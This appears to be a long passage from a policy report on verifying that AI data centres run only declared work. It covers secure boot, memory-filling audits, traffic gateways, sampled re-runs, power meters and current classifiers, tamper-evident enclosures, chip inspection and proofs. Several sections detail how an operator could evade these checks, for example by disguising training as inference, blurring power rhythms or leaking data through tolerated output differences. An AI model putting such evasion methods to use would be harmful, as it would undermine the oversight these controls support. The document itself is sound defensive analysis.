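One approach is to make secure boot, which checks firmware signatures at start-up, impossible to disable. Chips often have an option to turn it off, and a firmware update could remove that option. If this worked, the prover could never start unapproved firmware, so there would be no gap to detect. However, Baker and colleagues note that vendors' previous attempts left exploitable flaws.

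Another option is a hardware counter that increases by one for every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and that nothing can turn back. If the counter is unchanged after a month, the verifier knows that the chip never ran without properly signed firmware during that month, whereas a challenge covers only one moment. Baker and colleagues specify that the counter must be large enough not to overflow. At two billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to its starting value after 2.1 seconds, but a 64-bit counter would take about 292 years. An update could not add such a circuit to existing chips.

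The verifier could also request signed firmware reports at random times, with a short deadline. Here, the condition D < *s* + *r* concerns the time needed to restart the chip with approved firmware. Restarting a GPU usually takes seconds, so the deadline could allow for internet delay and still be short enough. But like any signed report, these would not reveal that someone had taken control of approved firmware while it was running. The requests may also be incompatible with air-gapping, which means keeping a data centre disconnected from outside networks. An operator might want to do this to prevent theft of its models.

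All three proposals presuppose honest hardware:

| Proposal | Hardware that must be honest | What the proposal covers if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot that nobody can disable | The boot ROM and the circuits that check signatures | Every start of the chip |
| Counter for unsigned firmware | The counter, and whatever reports its value to the verifier | All the time since the last reading |
| Random queries with a deadline | The parts that measure the firmware and protect the signing key | The moments of the queries, and enough time around them to rule out a restart |

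The random queries resemble the timed GPU challenges, but their deadline only limits when the report arrives, so hardware that signs a false measurement can still meet it. Electricity meters are the one method Baker and colleagues list that does not rely on the chip's own hardware, but they show only that the machine has kept running.

Baker and colleagues also warn that in secure boot the firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its own properties. A verifier could check the firmware independently by taking a sample of chips apart layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds it. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only a small part, such as the code that runs first. This would let the verifier test the hardware assumption instead of accepting it, but it would require physical access and destroy the sampled chips.

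Another proposal in the same report would have the chip slow itself down unless it regularly received confirmation that its owner was complying. A prover could then not benefit for long from a missed check, but the verifier would again have to trust the chip to enforce the slowdown.

### Hidden work as leftover memory

*notes on software based compute usage verification*, posted in December 2025, analyzes the gap mathematically. Its author developed the ideas with Nathan Sheffield, who had not reviewed the text, and warns that it probably contains major errors.

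The model limits hidden work by the memory available to it. The verifier keeps most of the prover's memory full of data that the prover must preserve, so any other computation has to make do with what is left. For a memory of size N and a small fraction ε, the model lets hidden work use

- a read-only input of size N
- εN of ordinary working memory
- the remaining (1 − ε)N as borrowed memory, which the program may overwrite but must return to its original contents.

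Complexity theorists call the borrowed part catalytic space. The author thinks it is probably of little use to a hidden program. If ε is 1% and an H100 has 100 GB of memory (the note's rounded figure), the hidden program has 1 GB of ordinary memory, enough for a model with about 500 million parameters at two bytes each.

A protocol counts as secure if it catches, with at least 99% probability, a prover who computes anything apart from the permitted job that would not fit within these limits. It must also never accuse an honest prover, and it may at most double the permitted job's memory use or running time, not counting a fixed start-up overhead.

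The simplest version verifies that a machine is doing nothing. The verifier fills 99% of the machine's memory with random data and asks for the data back at the end. No deadline is necessary because the machine is assumed to have nowhere else to put the data. But at the note's assumed speed of 0.1 GB per second for the verifier's connection, each 99 GB transfer would take 16.5 minutes.

A faster version sends very little data:

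1. The verifier sends 100 random bits. The prover uses a deliberately slow function to expand them into enough data to fill 99% of its memory.
2. The verifier sends another 100 random bits, which the prover expands into an equally long string with a fast function.
3. The prover multiplies the stored data and the new string bit by bit, adds up the results, and replies with a single bit that gives whether the total is odd or even.
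4. The verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 without a pause. It reports the prover if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice the honest time.

A prover that has discarded part of the data can guess each answer correctly about half the time, so it would pass ten audits about once in a thousand attempts. Recomputing the missing data would take too long, because the slow function is designed to take at least ten times as long as the interval between audits. Since the next audit follows immediately, the prover has no time for anything else.

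This argument assumes that computing an answer takes exactly as long as sending the next 100 bits. The author says there is no reason for that to be true. The note's own figures for the H100 are 125 nanoseconds to send 100 bits and about 31 milliseconds just to read 99 GB from the GPU's memory. The audits would therefore have to be much further apart, and the slow function much slower.

The deadline would also be longer. A disk could return about 0.6 GB to the GPU in 62 milliseconds (twice 31), which is less than the 1% that the protocol already leaves free. Host memory, which the note's model omits, could return about 4 GB over PCIe. Each audit also requires about three billion hashes, so an honest answer would probably take longer than 31 milliseconds, leaving time to move even more data.

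The author believes a verifier could rule out help from the disk but calls it "fairly dicey" whether it could stop the host's processor from doing part of the calculation. Replacing the bit-by-bit product with a matrix multiplication might help, because GPUs have a larger advantage over ordinary processors at that operation. The author had not tested the protocol on an H100 or worked out the case of several GPUs.

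Back-to-back audits can verify only an idle machine. For a GPU with a permitted job, the author sketches a protocol in which the verifier scrambles the memory and supplies an obfuscated program, whose workings the prover cannot read. The program unscrambles the data, carries out one step of the job and scrambles the result. The prover would have to preserve almost all of its memory without being able to interpret it. But the obfuscation would add enormous overhead, and the author describes the security analysis as "plausibly false".

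The author also doubts whether memory is the right measure, and suggests a definition that takes time into account. It might require the prover to have little free memory most of the time, or to periodically erase much of what it has stored. Periodic erasure would limit how long a hidden job could run, even if individual audits missed it.

### Filling the gap, or checking it afterwards

A verifier could instead accept the loss of output and keep the GPUs busy. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers proofs of work or memory that take up more than 95% of computation, leaving developers little for secret work. This approach might suit a treaty meant to slow AI development, but it would defeat the purpose of allowing operators to run approved models.

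*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes checking records of past output. All network traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device that records cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix the content of the traffic without revealing it. The verifier later picks a recorded output at random, so the prover cannot prepare for a particular moment. The verifier then asks the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts that output well. The GPUs could still run undeclared work, but the prover could send out little of what that work produced, provided no traffic bypassed the recording device.

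## Evidence from outside the untrusted machine

Network traffic recorders, power meters, inspectors, and second computers that repeat part of the work are all outside the GPU and its host, so a verifier can use them without trusting either. Each can provide evidence for something a remote verifier would otherwise have to assume, such as that no other device is answering the challenges for the GPU. But somebody has to install the equipment on the prover's site and guard it.

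| Source of evidence | Signal, and where the verifier captures it | Missing assumption it restores | What the prover could still hide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A count of the chips in the building | Which hardware is present | Other buildings, and changes after the visit | In use for export checks, proposed for treaties |
| Network tap | Hashes of traffic at the cluster's boundary | No outside helper, and honest arrival times | Work whose results stay inside | Designed, not built |
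| Recomputation | Sampled records, re-run on hardware the verifier trusts | The declared program produced the output | Work that left no record | Proposed, with parts tested |
| Power sensor | Current in a GPU's cable or the building's supply | Little spare capacity for other work | Work within the margin of error | Tested on single GPUs and in simulation |
| Enclosure with a security processor | Data beside the chip, and attempts to open the case | The hardware is still as inspectors found it | Anything that exploits a flaw in the enclosure or processor | Proposed |
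| Jointly checked chip | The layout of sampled chips, in a laboratory | An honest root of trust | Changes that the examination misses | Proposed |

### Inspection and inventory

An inspector in a data centre can count the GPUs and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. The verifier then knows what hardware the prover has in that building, and doesn't have to assume it when using a timed challenge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

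A registry is easiest to keep for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement could therefore track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work as long as nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Tracking would not find chips sold before it began.

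An inspection shows only what was in the building that day. To extend the result, five of the eight proposals add tamper-proof cameras.

Inspectors can also settle the exclusivity claim completely when the GPUs have no power, because an unpowered GPU runs nothing. Someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten treat such a shutdown as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubt, though it also stops permitted work.

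### Tapped links

The verifier can monitor a cluster that stays in use by recording its traffic and later checking a random sample, as *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that could record the traffic on every cable between a cluster and the outside world.

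1. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information.
2. A processor supplied by the verifier hashes the contents of the packets.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. If the verifier later picks a hash to check, the prover must bring the matching data to a secure facility.

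Neither party has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only correct hashes leave the site. The warden needs random numbers for some header fields. To generate them, the prover and verifier each commit to a number before either reveals one, and the warden combines the two.

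With the gateway in place, a helper outside the cluster can answer a challenge only if the messages cross a recorded link, and the prover would have to account for those messages later. Both sides also note when each hash arrives, so the prover cannot backdate the record. One GPU in the cluster can still help another, however. The gateway makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work.

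Some information would still leak. If a re-run cannot reproduce a language model's output exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the leak could reach 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The design also sets no limit on hidden information coming in, because users' prompts can contain almost anything.

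Exact re-runs would close the largest leak. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that a model gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch of requests are the same. The prover would have to log all three.

Nobody has yet built the gateway. A software simulation of the warden processed about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Similar devices have reached that speed with specialised hardware, and the researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also depends on the cluster having no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio, which physical security would have to prevent.

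### Repeating a sample of the declared work

A recorded hash is of little use until somebody checks the computation behind it. The verifier does not have to check them all. Suppose it picks *k* records at random and the prover has misreported a share *p* of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

By sampling 3,200 records, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports 0.1% of all records, however many there are. If only 0.05% are false, the chance falls to 80%, but a prover who kept that up through a week of daily samples would have about a one in 73,000 chance of escaping detection. These figures assume that every false record fails its re-run.

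Recomputation provides evidence for the code claim without relying on the GPU's firmware. If rerunning the declared model on the declared input gives exactly the recorded output, the verifier does not need the driver to report which program ran. Recomputation provides no evidence about work that produced no output at the gateway.

Deciding where to do the re-runs is harder, because the verifier wants hardware it can trust, but the prover does not want its models and customers' data to leave its control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and calls this "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest using identical GPUs that nobody trusts, with taps to control what goes in and out. A simple device that the verifier does trust could withhold the recorded answer from those GPUs so that they could not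 copy it, then compare it with their results.

Even with a trusted facility, a prover could design code and data to fool a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list how to detect this as an open problem.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Power readings can provide evidence about work that never reaches the gateway, because every operation uses energy. A meter on the supply cable measures this energy without relying on the host or the GPU. However, the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls.

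Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out. They call this quantity β and measure it as a share of what the machine could do in the same time in the declared number format. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of that capacity, β is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = *h*(r_max − r_min)/r_hidden + ΔP/(r_hidden × F)

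time limit = (1 − *h*)γ

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy per operation for the declared work, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per operation for hidden work. ΔP is the uncertainty in the power the machine uses for everything except computing, and F is the machine's peak speed. The factor γ is how much faster the hidden work could run in another number format.

The energy limit exists because the verifier has to allow for the most energy the declared work could need, while the prover may have done that work with the least and could use the difference to power hidden work. The time limit exists because hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

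On an A100, declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and the cheapest hidden work used 0.51. The uncertainty in the other power was 41.2 watts. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and it can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where the two limits meet:

energy limit = 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

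A meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. This figure assumes that everything favours the prover at once, which may be impossible in practice. When the researchers tried to hide work, they managed 41% of declared capacity. A busier machine has less room for hidden work. If confirmed declared work took up 90% of capacity, the time limit alone would reduce β to 20%.

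More information lowers the worst case, and each row of the following table adds to the one above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---:|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from a re-run, but not the clock speed | About 100% |
| The clock speed, and where the chip keeps its data | 34% |
| Hidden work uses as much energy per operation as two tested AI workloads | 7.1% |
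| The GPU is never cold or idle | 5.9% |

The large drop to 34% requires an independent reading of the clock speed, because the voltage depends on it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might provide this reading, but say that no method is ready to deploy. A working sensor would also help with SAGE's timed checksum, which fails if the verifier has the wrong clock speed. The drop to 7.1% depends on an assumption about the hidden work, which a verifier cannot check.

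These figures are also probably too favourable to the verifier. The researchers took their energy readings from the GPU's own counter, on hardware they trusted. A meter outside the machine would also measure the power used for cooling and power conversion, which adds uncertainty.

### Recognising training from its current

The shape of the power signal may reveal what kind of work is running, even if total power does not. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cables that feed an H200 and took ten million readings per second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier needed five seconds of current data to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data.

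Four ways of disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28–69%. In each test, the classifier saw examples of three disguises and had to detect the fourth. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

However, a classifier can fail on recordings made by other researchers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new data from an H200. One flagged all the permitted prompt processing as training. The other flagged very little of it but completely missed one of three hidden training runs.

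Kimpson's own detector is trained only on permitted work and flags anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for nearly 95% of those hours, which makes the false-alarm result less impressive. At the same rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. The test also left out the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's method.

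A more basic problem is that the verifier needs a clean recording of the permitted work, made on the prover's own GPU. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the detector miss one hidden run entirely, without raising any alarm on permitted work. The verifier therefore has to control what the GPU runs during the recording, but it cannot do this if it trusts neither the host nor the firmware. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recording and later test the detector with known training.

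A power meter for a whole building is easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rise and fall in power use as large training runs alternate between computing and communication about once a second. In simulations, a meter that took two readings per second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

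An operator who controls the training schedule can blur this rhythm. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same quality. That is a deterrent, but a prover with plenty of GPUs might accept it. The meter also detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so permitted work that runs in regular batches could cause false alarms.

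### Enclosures and added security processors

Taps, meters and inspections are less reliable if the prover can later open a server and change it. A tamper-evident enclosure would reveal such tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting a security processor inside such an enclosure, alongside the AI chip, to monitor whether the chip is used according to agreed rules. The processor and enclosure together are called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

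A FlexHEG could restore several assumptions. Its enclosure keeps the hardware as inspectors left it, and its processor can identify the unit with its own key, without relying on the GPU's firmware. Because the processor sits next to the chip, it could also monitor traffic between GPUs that never reaches a gateway at the edge of the cluster.

The processor could still check only the data that passes through it, and a prover who owns the building has unlimited time to look for a weakness in its case. Baker and colleagues think that some network taps and sensors could be added to existing AI chips, but that the strongest taps would require new hardware around the chip. They also say that tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured.

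### Chips that both parties have checked

Rival states could try to establish that a suspect chip is itself trustworthy instead of surrounding it with other devices. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design of its security features, scanning the layout of finished chips, and checking that the two match. If this worked, even a state that distrusted NVIDIA could rely on the chip's signed reports.

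Examination may destroy the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. Suppose somebody has tampered with ten chips in a cluster of 1,000. Inspectors would need to take apart about 260 chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. In a fleet of 100,000 with the same share of tampered chips, they would need to take apart about 300, which is much easier to accept because it is 0.3% of the fleet instead of 26%.

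This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a bad chip when they examine one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and three co-authors, who conclude that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A state with influence over design, manufacture or packaging might make changes that an examination misses, and nobody could repair those changes once the chips were in use.

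### What a cryptographic proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation mathematically, without trusting the hardware that produced the proof. It shows that a particular program, run on data the prover has committed to, gives a particular output, and it reveals nothing else about the data. For sampled records, such proofs could replace the secure facility, and the prover could keep its models on its own machines.

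The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, needed about 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that at most 2.7% of the records were false. Ten GPUs would lower that limit to about 0.28%.

A proof describes only the relationship between a program, its input and its output, so it does not show that nothing else ran. A GPU could run both a permitted model and a forbidden one, and the proof for the permitted model would still be valid. The proof also does not identify which GPU ran the computation or when. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on power draw, add that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference with little computation, so a valid proof may not show how much real computing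 took place.

Proofs can still help account for the cluster's time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre might explain most of its chip-hours, then argue that too few remain for a violation. Proofs or re-runs can support the explanation, but the total number of chip-hours has to come from an inventory of the hardware.

### The dispute over trusted chips

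Cankaya and colleagues argue that rival states could verify an agreement without any processor that both of them trust. They avoid a shared processor mainly because it is hard to rule out that a state has tampered with a chip. In their design, each side relies on its own processors, and the only parts both must trust are simple optical ones, which are much easier to inspect.

External devices could also be deployed sooner than new on-chip security features, because they can monitor GPUs that are already in use. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more than adding a set of gateways. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration to cost less than the engineers' time, and the storage for recorded traffic to be a negligible share of a data centre's costs.

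The case for security hardware is that external evidence is too coarse. If a power meter cannot rule out a whole machine's worth of hidden work, it is a poor substitute for a reliable record from inside the chip. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and some of these features, such as secure boot, are already common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that many external methods will be hard to defend against a determined adversary, especially as training becomes more efficient and easier to spread across sites.

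Neither the gateway nor the security processor is clearly better for confidentiality. A gateway sends the verifier only hashes, but each re-run requires the prover to take its models and data to a facility where the verifier's equipment is present. A security processor could check the models and data in place. But if another state had tampered with the processor, it might leak the models it was supposed to protect.

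The argument from lead time seems decisive for an agreement that had to begin within a year or two, because most of the relevant GPUs would already be in data centres. Security hardware looks more useful for later generations of GPUs, where it could reduce the margin that taps and meters leave. It can be used alongside them, and Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers of verification so that one can catch what another misses. Their layers also include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need little new technology and could start sooner.

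### A worked example with 1,000 A100s

Suppose a prover declares a cluster of 1,000 A100s. The verifier does not trust the host or the firmware, but it has tapped every link out of the building and metered the power. Inspectors counted the GPUs when they installed the taps and meters, and cameras have monitored the racks since.

| Claim | What the verifier can now check | What remains uncertain |
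|---|---|---|
| Model | Inspectors can examine the boards and take a few chips apart | The chips they did not examine |
| Identity | Serial numbers match the sales records, and cameras would show a swap | Whether each label belongs to the chip beneath it |
| Location | The GPUs that inspectors counted are still in the building | Nothing, if the cameras are reliable |
| Code | 3,200 clean re-runs make it unlikely that over 0.1% of the records are false | The firmware, and any work that left no record |
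| Exclusivity | The tap limits what can leave, and the meter limits hidden work | Work within those limits |

The first four claims are now fairly well supported. Support for exclusivity is much weaker. If the single-GPU figures applied to the whole cluster, which Kimpson and colleagues have not established, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the capacity of 1,160 GPUs. Re-runs and a reliable reading of the clock speed would reduce this to 340 GPUs.

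The tap makes hidden work less useful by limiting how quickly data can leave the cluster unnoticed. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU and 0.1 hidden bits per token, the cluster could leak 200 kilobits per second. A one-terabyte model would take about 463 days to leak, but a ten-gigabyte model would take less than five days. Ten pages of text, perhaps the answer to a research question, would take about a second. The tap therefore offers good protection against the theft of a large secret model, but hardly any against a prover who keeps the model inside and needs only its answers.

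If the prover also had an undeclared site with computing power equal to 1,000 H100s, none of the readings from the declared cluster would change. The tap would stop the undeclared site from secretly answering challenges for the declared cluster, which is an improvement on purely remote checks, but the undeclared site could still train a model on its own.

To find that site, the verifier would need other methods, which work best on large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, and the undeclared site would be a tenth of that size. They also cite Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but whose search for large data centres located only 15% of the total. Smaller sites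 employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail.
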